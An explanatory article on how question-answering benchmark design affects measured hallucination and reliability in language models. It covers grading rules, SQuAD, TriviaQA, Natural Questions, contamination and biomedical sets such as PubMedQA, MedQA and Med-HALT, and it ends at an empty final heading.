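# How benchmark design affects measured hallucination and answer reliability in question-answering models

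## The parts of a hallucination score

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. A hallucination is a fluent, plausible answer that the model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the document it should have drawn on. Researchers use question-answering benchmarks to estimate how often a model hallucinates. A benchmark consists of a fixed set of questions, a stored answer to each, and a procedure for scoring the model's responses. The score depends on both the model and the procedure, so a reader who knows only the model's name can't interpret an advertised figure such as "4% hallucination".

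### One question from start to score

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, asked Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B, "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" The model replied that the protein inhibits the mTOR pathway, a chain of signals that helps control cell growth. This reply was specific and sounded confident, but it was wrong. The stored answer was that STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein, which carries fatty molecules between the membranes of a cell.

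Farquhar and colleagues gave the model only the question, which makes the test closed-book because the model must answer from memory. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also used closed-book questions so that an answer could come only from the model's training. In an open-book test, the evaluator also supplies a source passage, so the task depends more on reading than on memory. For STARD10, the passage might be a single sentence, "STARD10 is a lipid transfer protein that carries phosphatidylcholine" (phosphatidylcholine is a common membrane fat).

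The response is whatever the model returns, whether a word, a paragraph or a refusal. The reference answer is the answer the benchmark stores as correct. A grader, which may be a fixed rule, a person or another language model, decides whether the two match. The grader compares the response with the reference answer, not with the protein itself, so a poor reference answer produces poor grades. Matching can also take judgment. When Farquhar and colleagues asked the model the STARD10 question again, one of the new responses described a regulator of lipid metabolism that promotes the breakdown of lipids in the liver. The reference answer states something different, but both are about lipids, so a lax grader might accept the response.

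The score summarizes the grades. Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all questions. A hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a denominator that benchmarks define differently.

### Correct, wrong, abstained

Besides answering correctly or incorrectly, a model can abstain, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also count a request for more context as an abstention. They asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each gave a different, incorrect expansion rather than asking where the letters came from, as a careful person would have.

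The boundaries between the three outcomes need rules, and the rules are a matter of choice. The best-known set comes from Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, who built SimpleQA, a closed-book benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. Under their rules a response is

- correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it;
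- incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge;
- not attempted if it does not fully give the reference answer but does not contradict it either.

One sample question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds, with stated uncertainty, that van Dijk also scored counts as incorrect.

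Kim and colleagues instead define a hallucination as a *confident* error. They group low-confidence answers ("I am not sure but maybe ...") with refusals as expressed uncertainty, because a hedge, unlike a flat assertion, warns the reader to check. The same response, "I'm not sure, but maybe van Dijk", is therefore an error under SimpleQA's rules but not a hallucination under their definition. SimpleQA's "not attempted" category also covers more than admissions of ignorance. If a model replied to the protein question only that STARD10 is found mostly in the fluid of the cell, the remark would be true but would not answer the question, and SimpleQA's rules would put it in the same category as "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues, who also use three outcomes, describe the scheme as deliberately simple and would like evaluations to handle hedged language better.

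### Wrong compared with what?

Whether an answer counts as a hallucination depends on the standard used to judge it, and that standard has changed over the years. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any part of a summary that the original document did not support, even if it was true. With general-purpose models, the term came to include false statements about the world. These definitions can conflict. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher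 on general question answering might not, because it is true.

Their proposal is that every benchmark should declare its standard. The designer specifies a reference world *W*, which fixes what counts as true; the part of that world the model can see; and a policy *P* for conflicts, such as "the passage overrides general knowledge". The grader splits a response *y* to an input *x* into its separate claims, *C(y)*, and assigns each claim a value *T*, which is true, false or unknown. The response contains a hallucination if at least one claim comes out false:

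∃ *c* ∈ *C(y)* such that *T*<sub>*W,P*</sub>(*x*, *c*) = false

This notation looks more definitive than it is, because the result depends on how the benchmark designer chooses *W* and *P*. For example, a claim that is absent from the passage counts as false if the designer treats the passage as complete, and as unknown otherwise. The scheme still reveals when benchmarks use the same word for different measurements.

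Two standards matter most in question answering. A factual error is an answer that is false about the world. An unfaithful answer contradicts the supplied passage or adds to it, whether or not the answer is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example: if the passage states that water has a smell, then "water is odorless" is unfaithful but true. Answers to the protein question can be true or false and faithful or unfaithful, in every combination. STARD10 carries phosphatidylcholine and can also bind a second membrane fat, phosphatidylethanolamine (Kirschbaum, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026, *Differential lipid selectivity of StARD phospholipid transporters revealed by native MS*). The passages below are invented, and the second is deliberately false.

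| Supplied passage | Response | True? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARD10 carries phosphatidylcholine. | It carries phosphatidylcholine. | Yes | Yes |
| STARD10 carries phosphatidylcholine. | It carries phosphatidylcholine and also binds phosphatidylethanolamine. | Yes | No (adds to the passage) |
| STARD10 carries phosphatidylcholine. | It cannot carry any lipid. | No | No |
| STARD10 cannot carry any lipid. | It cannot carry any lipid. | No | Yes |
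| STARD10 cannot carry any lipid. | It carries lipids. | Yes | No (contradicts the passage) |

A grader who checks responses only against the passage will approve the false answer that copies a false passage, while one who checks only against real-world facts will approve the extra fact about phosphatidylethanolamine, even though the model did not get it from the document. Which error is worse depends on the use. For example, the second is worse for someone who wants to know what a contract provides, because true statements that are not in the contract do not help them.

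*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reserves "hallucination" for answers inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data, and treats falsehood about the world as a separate problem, factuality. For example, if a document places the latest Summer Olympics in Cape Town and a user asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is a hallucination even though it is true, while "Cape Town" is faithful but false. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the latest host. After the Paris games that answer is out of date, but it agrees with the training data, so on this view the model has not hallucinated. The distinction is fair but hard to apply, because evaluators can rarely inspect what a model trained on. Bang and colleagues have to assume that the training data included Wikipedia.

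Other benchmarks use an even narrower standard. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, defines a hallucination as content that its stored reference text doesn't support, so it uses that text in place of both the source passage and real-world facts. Researchers haven't agreed on a definition either. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error.

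### Errors that change and errors that stay

Even after an evaluator has checked an answer against facts about the world and found it false, it is still worth asking the question again to see whether the answer changes. When Farquhar and colleagues repeatedly asked a model about STARD10, its answers included the mTOR pathway, the breakdown of fat in the liver, the cell's internal scaffolding and the shuffling of genes before reproduction. They call an answer a confabulation when it is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed that governs the model's choice of words.

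A benchmark that asks each question only once can miss inconsistent answers. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug that targets the protein variant KRAS G12C. Given identical instructions, a model sometimes names this target correctly and sometimes names a different variant, KRAS G12D. If the one recorded answer is correct, the benchmark gives full credit even though the model does not answer reliably. Asking the question several times reveals the inconsistency, and Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy to measure how much the answers vary in meaning.

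Repeating a question does not expose an error that the model makes consistently. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey, gives the example of a common misconception that language models often repeat, that cracking one's knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. A model that has learned this may give the same false answer every time, and a check that looks only for disagreement will miss the error. A grader with a correct reference answer would mark it wrong on the first attempt. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a benchmark designed to test for such errors, calls them imitative falsehoods, false statements that are likely given the model's training text.

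In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) offer a working definition of a stable error. They take the model's answer when it always picks the most probable next word, then draw fifteen more answers with some randomness. If all sixteen mean the same thing and are wrong, the error is self-consistent. This definition doesn't specify a cause. Tan and colleagues suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later stages of training, but leave the question open. *TruthfulQA* allows that a model may also answer wrongly because of a question's odd syntax, without having learned the falsehood. Repeating a question can therefore show that an error is stable, but it takes further evidence to show that the model learned the error from training data.

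These categories overlap. Confabulations and stable errors are both factual errors when answers are judged against real-world facts, and they differ only in whether the wrong answer changes when the question is repeated.

Kim and colleagues also use "confabulation", but for an error that no rewording of the question, change of instruction or change in the randomness of sampling corrects. If any such change produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. Their definition therefore depends on whether the right answer ever appears, while Farquhar and colleagues' depends on whether the answer changes. A wrong answer about sotorasib is a confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues but a semantic illusion for Kim and colleagues. The knuckle-cracking belief, if no rewording corrected it, would be a confabulation only for Kim and colleagues. STARD10 could be a confabulation under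 both definitions, provided that every variant drew a confident wrong answer. Kim and colleagues' label also depends on how many variants the evaluator tries, since one more rewording might always produce the right answer.

### What "reliable" can mean

In engineering, reliability means more than a low error rate, though people often call a model reliable to mean only that it is seldom wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on fields such as nuclear safety and divides reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. A reliable question-answering model should make few errors, give the same answer when asked again, express its uncertainty accurately, and decline to answer when appropriate.

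None of these guarantees the others. A model can consistently repeat the knuckle-cracking myth, or avoid all wrong answers by declining every question. The technical counterpart of honesty about uncertainty is calibration, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Wei and colleagues explain that a perfectly calibrated model is right on 75% of the questions where it states 75% confidence. But a model that stated 60% confidence in every answer and was right 60% of the time would also be perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence scores would not help users identify the wrong answers. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore distinguishes calibration from discrimination, the ability of a confidence score to separate successes from failures.

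To decline at the right moment, a model must both detect its uncertainty and act on it. The OpenAI paper *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a model that was asked for a researcher's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Wei and colleagues' ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and declines those where it is not confident.

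An evaluator can change a hallucination score substantially without changing the model. The score depends on which questions the evaluator asks and whether they come with a source passage. Multiple-choice questions make lucky guesses easier than open-ended questions do. Graders differ in strictness, and scoring rules differ in how they penalize errors and abstentions and in which responses they count in the denominator. Evaluators can estimate a model's confidence by asking the model to state it or by asking the same question repeatedly. If the headline score is an average over several benchmarks, it also depends on how the evaluator selects and weights them.

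## Choosing questions: what reading-comprehension sets test

An evaluator must first choose a source of questions. Many hallucination studies take theirs from reading-comprehension sets, which researchers built between 2016 and 2019 to test whether a program could answer questions about a text. Some question writers had the text in front of them, some already knew the answer, and some were using a search engine to find it. A question's origin affects what a correct answer shows, especially when a later evaluator asks the question without its text.

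### Questions written from a passage

The best-known set is SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) took paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions about each paragraph. Workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a span, an unbroken stretch of the text. The set has 107,785 question-answer pairs, and the version in common use is SQuAD 1.1.

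One passage defines precipitation as condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity". A worker asked, "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity". A program must find the right phrase, recognize that "under" introduces a cause here rather than a place, and return the one word, all of which it can do without knowing any physics.

The usual score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If *P* is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference answer, and *R* is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response, then F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). If the reference answer is "gravity", the response "under gravity" has *P* = 1/2 and *R* = 1, so its F1 is 2/3, or about 67 on the 100-point scale that most papers use. The benchmark score is the average over all questions.

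A high F1 shows that a program can find the right span when there is one. Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph, so a program can pick whichever phrase looks most related to the question without checking whether the paragraph supports it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which addresses this by adding 53,775 questions that the paragraph can't answer. The workers who wrote these questions had to refer to things in the paragraph and make sure that it contained a plausible wrong answer.

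One of these paragraphs, from an article on the US Endangered Species Act, mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The paragraph doesn't name it, so the right response is to abstain. A program that looks for the nearest name of a law will return "Bald Eagle Protection Act", the wrong answer the worker had in mind. Across the set, about half of the wrong answers that programs gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the one the worker had in mind.

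On an unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0, abstaining earns full marks and any answer earns zero. Because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions are unanswerable, a program that always abstains scores 48.9. The best of the three systems in the 2018 experiments scored 66.3, against 89.5 for people, though the same design had scored 85.8 on SQuAD 1.1. A single SQuAD 2.0 score combines the ability to answer questions with the ability to recognize when to abstain, so an evaluator who cares about hallucination should report results on the unanswerable questions separately. Rajpurkar and colleagues also checked 100 of the questions labeled unanswerable and found that the paragraph did answer 7 of them, so a correct answer to any of those 7 would score zero.

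### Questions from quizzes, searches and conversations

Quiz writers work from facts they already know. For *TriviaQA*, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) collected 95,956 question-answer pairs from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites, and only then searched Wikipedia and the web for documents that might support the answers. One question asks which acclaimed 1961 commando film drew on the Dodecanese Campaign, an Allied attempt to capture islands in the Aegean Sea during the Second World War. The answer is *The Guns of Navarone*.

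TriviaQA's weak part is its supporting documents, which Joshi and colleagues kept just because they contained the words of the answer. A human checker found that the Wikipedia documents had enough information to answer about 80% of the questions, and the web pages about 75%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by asking the questions closed-book. A high score then shows that a model can recall trivia, although some of the reference answers are faulty.

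For *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues wanted questions from people who did not know the answer, so they took queries of at least eight words that several users had typed into Google, such as "who owned most of the railroads in the 1800s". They paired each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results. An annotator then looked on the page for a long answer, usually a paragraph, and for a short answer inside it. Annotators found a long answer for 49% of the examples and a short or yes/no answer for 36%. Kwiatkowski and colleagues kept the examples with no answer because they consider deciding whether to answer a core part of the task. The set has 307,373 questions for training, 7,830 for development (tuning a system before its final test) and 7,842 held back for testing.

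They also argue that a program can spot SQuAD 2.0's deliberately unanswerable questions with little reasoning, whereas telling whether a page fully answers a stranger's query takes real reading. By the time they wrote, in 2019, systems had outscored people on both versions of SQuAD, which is consistent with the criticism but doesn't prove it.

Hallucination researchers often use NQ-Open, a cut-down version of Natural Questions. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, made it by discarding the Wikipedia page paired with each question and keeping only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). That left 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. One example is "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", with the answer "Zone Improvement Plan". The filter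 also removed every question for which the annotator had found no answer, so a high score on NQ-Open doesn't show that a model can detect when an answer is missing.

Lee and colleagues also found that which method of searching Wikipedia for evidence works better depends on whether the question's writer knew the answer. They compared BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, with a neural network they trained to find relevant passages. On Natural Questions the network led, with 33.3% of answers exactly right against 26.5% for BM25. BM25 led on TriviaQA, by 47.1% to 45.0%, and on SQuAD, by 33.2% to 20.2%. They attribute BM25's lead to the hints people put into questions when they know the answer and, on SQuAD, also to writers reusing many words from the paragraph in front of them. Part of the SQuAD gap arises because all its questions come from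 the same 536 articles, which distorts the training of such a network. They advised researchers to stop using SQuAD for systems that learn to search for their own evidence.

Many questions in *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018) make sense only as part of a conversation. To create the set, pairs of crowdworkers discussed a passage, with one asking questions and the other answering. It has 127,000 questions from about 8,000 conversations, on texts ranging from children's stories to news. In one story, Jessica is turning 80 and expects her granddaughter, her daughter and her daughter's husband. The questioner asks whether she planned to have any visitors (yes), then "How many?" (three), then "Who?" No span of the story gives the answer "three", so the answerer writes it freely and highlights the sentences that support it. In a sample of 150 questions, about 70% depended on earlier turns.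 Only 1.3% of the questions in the full set have no answer in the passage, so CoQA is of little use for measuring abstention.

| Set | Who wrote the questions | Passage in view? | Answer | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Crowdworkers | Yes | A span | Finding a span that is certain to exist |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Crowdworkers | Yes | A span or an abstention | Finding a span, and noticing when there is none |
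| TriviaQA | Quiz enthusiasts | No | A short phrase, usually a name | Recalling a fact, if asked closed-book |
| Natural Questions | Google users | No | A paragraph and a short answer, or neither | Finding an answer on a long page, and noticing when it is missing |
| NQ-Open | Google users | No | At most five tokens | Recalling or looking up a fact that people search for |
| CoQA | Crowdworkers in conversation | Yes | Free text with a supporting span | Following a conversation about a passage |

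### High scores without the intended reading

The last column is accurate only if programs answer the questions in the intended way, and two early studies showed that they often didn't. Both studies tested systems that predate today's large language models, so their results are out of date, but their methods are still useful for checking a new benchmark.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one sentence to the end of a SQuAD paragraph. The sentence resembled the question but did not answer it. In one example, the question asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. The added sentence described a quarterback named Jeff Dean, with jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". One leading system changed its answer from Elway to Dean.

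A program made these sentences by swapping the question's names, numbers and adjectives for similar or opposite ones, inserting a made-up answer of the right type, and turning the result into a statement. Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that conflicted with the true answer. Jia and Liang then tried up to five versions per question on each system and kept the one that lowered its score the most. On 1,000 questions, the average F1 of 16 systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

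Keeping only the worst of five results is harsh because anyone slips occasionally, and under that rule people's F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5. A fairer version adds one randomly chosen approved sentence. People then scored 89.2, while the 16 systems averaged 46.6. Much of the systems' original success must have come from matching the question's words to nearby text.

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested systems without the real question or without the real passage. They either shuffled the questions or replaced the passages with random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. On several datasets, this made little difference. In the Children's Book Test, a system reads 20 sentences of a story and fills in a word missing from the next. For missing verbs, one system scored 55.7% without the story and 52.5% with it. On Who-did-What,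 a dataset built from news articles, a system with the passage but no real question still scored 52.2%, compared with 67.0% with both. On one of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a collection of artificial puzzles, a system scored 91% with only the question and 93% with both.

SQuAD did well on this test. QANet, then one of the strongest systems, had an F1 of 79.1 with both the question and the passage, 14.8 with the passage alone and 4.0 with the question alone. This is compatible with Jia and Liang's finding that systems needed both but compared them superficially. The question-only score does not carry over to current models, because QANet could only pick a span from the text it was given, which in that condition was gibberish. A language model can answer "What causes precipitation to fall?" from memory, so evaluators have to measure the effect of removing the passage again for these models.

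### Current models and memorized questions

Accuracy on these sets is no longer a good way to rank the strongest models. Systems passed the human score on SQuAD years ago, and even an older open model can do well when it has the passage. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, tested OPT-30B, a 2022 model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Under a lenient matching rule, it answered 82.3% of CoQA questions correctly with the passage and 50.6% of TriviaQA questions without one. Today's leading models are far more capable, so a high score from one of them on SQuAD or CoQA is unremarkable.

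A model's score may also partly reflect memorization of the test itself. The questions and answers have been public for years, and the model may have been trained on them, a problem researchers call contamination. In a closed-book test, contamination is hard to distinguish from the knowledge the test is meant to measure. A model that learned about *The Guns of Navarone* from an encyclopedia has that knowledge, but one that memorized the quiz page may also answer correctly and then fail when the wording changes.

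Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for contamination by rewording questions from MMLU, which is a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, not a reading-comprehension set. OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects so that each described its key terms instead of naming them. Six models answered both versions. Their average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 54.5% on the rewritten ones. The drop was 19.8 points in both law and ethics, 13.5 in computer science, 8.3 in biology, 5.1 in mathematics and 2.1 in history.

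The subject figures need caution because each rests on about 17 questions, so a single question moves one model's score by about 6 points. The paper's two sets of results are also inconsistent, because the subject scores imply an average of 66.0% on the original wording, which would make the overall drop 11.5 points. A rewritten question may also be vaguer or harder than the original, which would lower accuracy even if no model had memorized anything. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored no lower on them.

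Reddy M and Karmakar looked for contamination in two other ways. A web search found the correct answer and much of the wording for 13.8% of 513 questions, so a model could have seen them, though this doesn't show that it did. They then blanked out a word of the question or one of the wrong options and had the models restore it. By this test, 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization. That figure is probably too high, since a model can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence.

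A model that has memorized benchmark questions will probably answer some correctly that it would otherwise get wrong, so its measured hallucination rate will be lower than on new questions. The MMLU results do not show how large this effect is on SQuAD, TriviaQA or NQ-Open. An evaluator can test for it by rewording a sample of the questions, having a person confirm that the meaning and difficulty have not changed, and comparing error rates on the original and reworded versions.

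### Why hallucination researchers still use these sets

Much of the continuing use comes from people who build hallucination detectors, tools that flag answers likely to be wrong. They need an easy way to establish which answers are wrong, and Kuhn and colleagues chose question answering partly because this takes less human labor than in a task such as summarization. Detector builders also need many errors, and mid-sized open models still make plenty on these questions. Another advantage of old sets is that earlier detectors have already been run on them.

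*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) tested three open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SQuAD, Natural Questions and the biomedical set BioASQ. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged each response against the reference answer, and hallucination detectors had to predict those judgments. The resulting scores measure the detectors' performance, not the models' hallucination rates.

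The choice of questions also affects how well hallucination detectors perform. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, measured how well disagreement among a model's repeated answers exposes errors. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random correct one. Chance is 0.5. For Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, AUROC was 0.778 on TriviaQA, 0.705 on SQuAD and 0.676 on NQ-Open. The method misses some errors because the model repeats them. On SQuAD, about 12% of this model's hallucinations were identical in all ten attempts.

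### Asking a passage question without its passage

Researchers can easily ask a reading set's questions closed-book by treating the set as a plain list of questions and reference answers. This causes the most trouble with SQuAD, because its writers assumed that the reader had the paragraph. Lee and colleagues cite a question about which AAA auto club, other than the one for Southern California, "chose to simplify the divide". The divide is the boundary between northern and southern California, but the question doesn't explain that. A model that gets it wrong may know the fact but not understand what the question refers to.

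Other questions remain clear without the passage but no longer have a single answer. The precipitation passage also comes with a question about another main form of precipitation besides drizzle, rain, snow, sleet and hail. The reference answer is "graupel" (soft ice pellets), the remaining item in the passage's list. Without the list, "freezing rain" is a fair reply. A grader who follows the reference answer will mark it wrong, which raises the measured hallucination rate even though the reply is true.

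With SQuAD 2.0, removing the passage can change the correct response from abstaining to answering. The paragraph that mentions the 1937 whaling treaty doesn't name it, so a model limited to that paragraph should abstain, but a model answering from memory should give the name, the International Agreement for the Regulation of Whaling, if it knows it. An evaluator who drops the paragraph but keeps the "unanswerable" label will penalize the true answer and reward "I don't know". Many CoQA questions, such as "Who?", can't be answered without the story and the conversation.

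TriviaQA and NQ-Open are safer sources of closed-book questions than SQuAD, because their writers weren't looking at a passage. NQ-Open still has some of the same problems, since its reference answers come from a single Wikipedia page and Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that real queries often have several acceptable answers. An evaluator who wants to use SQuAD closed-book should first have people read the questions without the paragraphs and discard any that are unclear or have more than one good answer.

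## Choosing questions: what biomedical sets test

Most people can see that a question about "the divide" has lost its context, but it usually takes a specialist to spot the same fault in a question about a drug or a protein. A wrong answer about a drug can also injure someone. Researchers have therefore built separate question sets for medicine and biology. They took questions from research papers, licensing exams and conversations about health, and devised other tests specifically to make models hallucinate. A question's source determines what its reference answer represents, which may be one paper's conclusion, an exam board's preferred option or a physician's idea of a good reply.

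### Questions from the research literature

BioASQ is an annual competition that, according to *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025), began with classifying biomedical documents and answering questions with extracts from scientific articles, and has since added tasks such as summarizing several documents at once. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) explains that experts write the questions to reflect what biomedical researchers need to know. Each question calls for a yes or no, a factoid (one short fact), a list or a summary. The 2019 edition had 2,747 training questions and 500 test questions, far fewer than SQuAD has, because few people are qualified to write and answer them.

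Two error rates "on BioASQ" may not be comparable, because evaluators often use only part of the set and some of its questions are easier to guess than others. One yes/no question, which *MedCite* (2025) reproduces, is "Is medical hydrology the same as Spa?" The reference answer is "yes". A model can get many yes/no questions right by guessing, but the question about the function of STARD10 needs at least a phrase in reply, and a model will almost never guess what a protein does. The *MedCite* experiments used 618 yes/no questions, while Farquhar and colleagues had models answer BioASQ questions in whole sentences. Both removed the supporting passages.

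Many research papers have a question as their title. *PubMedQA* (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) collected such papers from PubMed, a search engine for biomedical literature, and used each title as the question and the abstract, minus its conclusion, as the passage. One question is whether giving patients statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) before coronary bypass surgery reduces atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, afterwards. In the abstract, 16% of patients who had taken statins developed it, against 33% of the others. The removed conclusion was that statins seem to help, so the reference answer is "yes".

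Two annotators, both training as physicians, labeled 1,000 of these questions "yes", "no" or "maybe". One read the conclusion, and the other answered from the rest of the abstract. They discussed their disagreements and dropped any question they could not settle, which probably removed some of the most ambiguous ones. The final labels are 55.2% "yes", 33.8% "no" and 11.0% "maybe". In a sample of 200 questions, 96.5% required reasoning about numbers, most often a comparison between groups of patients, as in the statin study. Half of the 1,000 questions form the test set.

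Researchers run PubMedQA in three ways, and the differences are large enough to make a bare "PubMedQA score" hard to interpret:

- In the standard version, the model sees the abstract without its conclusion. One of the annotators scored 78.0% this way and the best system of 2019 scored 68.1%. Always answering "yes" scores 55.2%.
- In an easier version, the model sees the conclusion, which usually states the answer outright.
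- In a version that *SEMA-RAG* labels PubMedQA*, the model gets no abstract and has to find evidence for itself.

Removing the whole abstract can cause a milder form of the problem SQuAD has without its paragraphs. One question *MedCite* used asks whether anorectal endosonography, an ultrasound examination of the rectum and anus, is valuable in dyschesia (difficulty passing stools), and the reference answer is "yes". The question names the condition but doesn't say what counts as valuable, so a model without the abstract has to guess what the study measured.

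### Licensing exams

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2021) introduced MedQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions and answers from medical board exams, which test whether a person knows enough to practice medicine. It has 12,723 questions in English, 34,251 in simplified Chinese and 14,123 in traditional Chinese. Some ask for a single fact, such as a symptom of schizophrenia. Others describe a patient and ask for the most likely diagnosis, the right treatment or the next test, so the model has to combine several facts.

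An item from *What Disease does this Patient Have?* describes a 23-year-old woman, 22 weeks pregnant, who has had burning on urination since the day before. The options are the antibiotics ampicillin, ceftriaxone, doxycycline and nitrofurantoin, and the reference answer is nitrofurantoin. The model must recognize a probable urinary infection and take the pregnancy into account when choosing the drug. Scoring is simple because the grader only compares the model's letter with the reference letter.

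MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with more than 194,000 questions from the entrance exams for postgraduate medical training in India. The questions cover 21 subjects and about 2,400 topics, and each comes with an explanation of the answer. When the set was new, the best systems answered only 47% correctly, according to *Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Classification of Medical Subjects* (2024).

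*Med-HALT* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2023) reports an average question length of about 12 tokens for the Indian exam set, MedMCQA, and 118 for the US set, the English part of MedQA. A 12-token question has little room for a patient's history, so MedMCQA probably depends more on recalling isolated facts and the English part of MedQA more on working through a case.

### Tests built to provoke or detect hallucination

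Pal and colleagues built Med-HALT, the Medical Domain Hallucination Test, to measure hallucination directly. It has three reasoning tests, each using 18,866 questions from medical exams in India, Spain, Taiwan and the United States.

- The False Confidence Test would propose an answer chosen at random, perhaps doxycycline, and ask the model to judge whether it is correct and explain why.
- The None of the Above Test would replace nitrofurantoin with "None of the above", which becomes the reference answer.
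- The Fake Questions Test would substitute a nonsensical medical question, written by an expert or by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, to see whether the model notices.

Four memory tests use 4,916 items from PubMed. In two of them, the model must supply an article's web link when given its abstract or title. In the other two, it must supply the title when given the link or PubMed number.

A model could get full marks on two of the reasoning tests by rejecting everything, because "none of the above" is always the right choice in one and every question is fake in the other. Falcon 40B, an open model from 2023, scored 99.9% on the fake questions. Pal and colleagues conclude that it can tell real questions from fake ones, but showing that would require a mixture of both. In the "none of the above" test, removing the correct answer may also leave another option that a physician could defend, because exam questions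 tend to ask for the *best* option.

The scoring has problems too. Pal and colleagues award 1 point for a correct answer, deduct 0.25 for a wrong one and average the results, so no score can exceed 1. Yet they report a score of 52.37 for Llama 2 70B on the False Confidence Test, where its accuracy of 42.2% should give about 0.28. Their accuracy figures are safer to use. The instructions, which *Gemini Goes to Med School* (2024) reprints, also invite the model to say "I do not know" but require its reply to name one of the options. The formula has no separate value for abstaining.

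*MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can recognize a hallucination, not whether it produces one. For each of 10,000 questions from PubMedQA, a language model, Qwen2.5-14B, wrote a false answer using the question, the abstract and the true answer. The false answer had to be within 10% of the true answer's length so that length would not reveal which was false. Three other models compared the two answers without the abstract and picked the one that looked more accurate. A false answer counted as hard if all three picked it, medium if two did and easy if one did. A separate check was meant to remove any "false" answer that meant the same as the true one.

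The best model's F1 on the hard answers was 0.625. F1 has the same formula here as for word overlap, but *P* is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, and *R* is the share of hallucinated answers that the model flags. If half the answers in such a test are false, a program that flags every answer has *P* = 1/2 and *R* = 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.67, higher than the best model's score on the hard answers. Pandit and colleagues found that models did better when they could see the abstract or could reply "not sure".

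MedHallu counts more than false statements as hallucinations. About 76% of its hallucinated answers are classed as misinterpretations of the question. In the example for that category, the question is whether high-dose vitamin C improves survival in sepsis, and the answer is that vitamin C is a water-soluble vitamin involved in immune function. That is true but does not answer the question, so SimpleQA's rules would grade it "not attempted". Another category covers incomplete answers, such as "Penicillin kills bacteria" in reply to a question about how penicillin treats strep throat. Only some of the set consists of false statements, such as the claim that aspirin reduces inflammation by blocking calcium channels. A high MedHallu score therefore only partly reflects how well a model spots false statements, since it also depends on spotting irrelevant and incomplete answers.

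### Conversations with a physician's checklist

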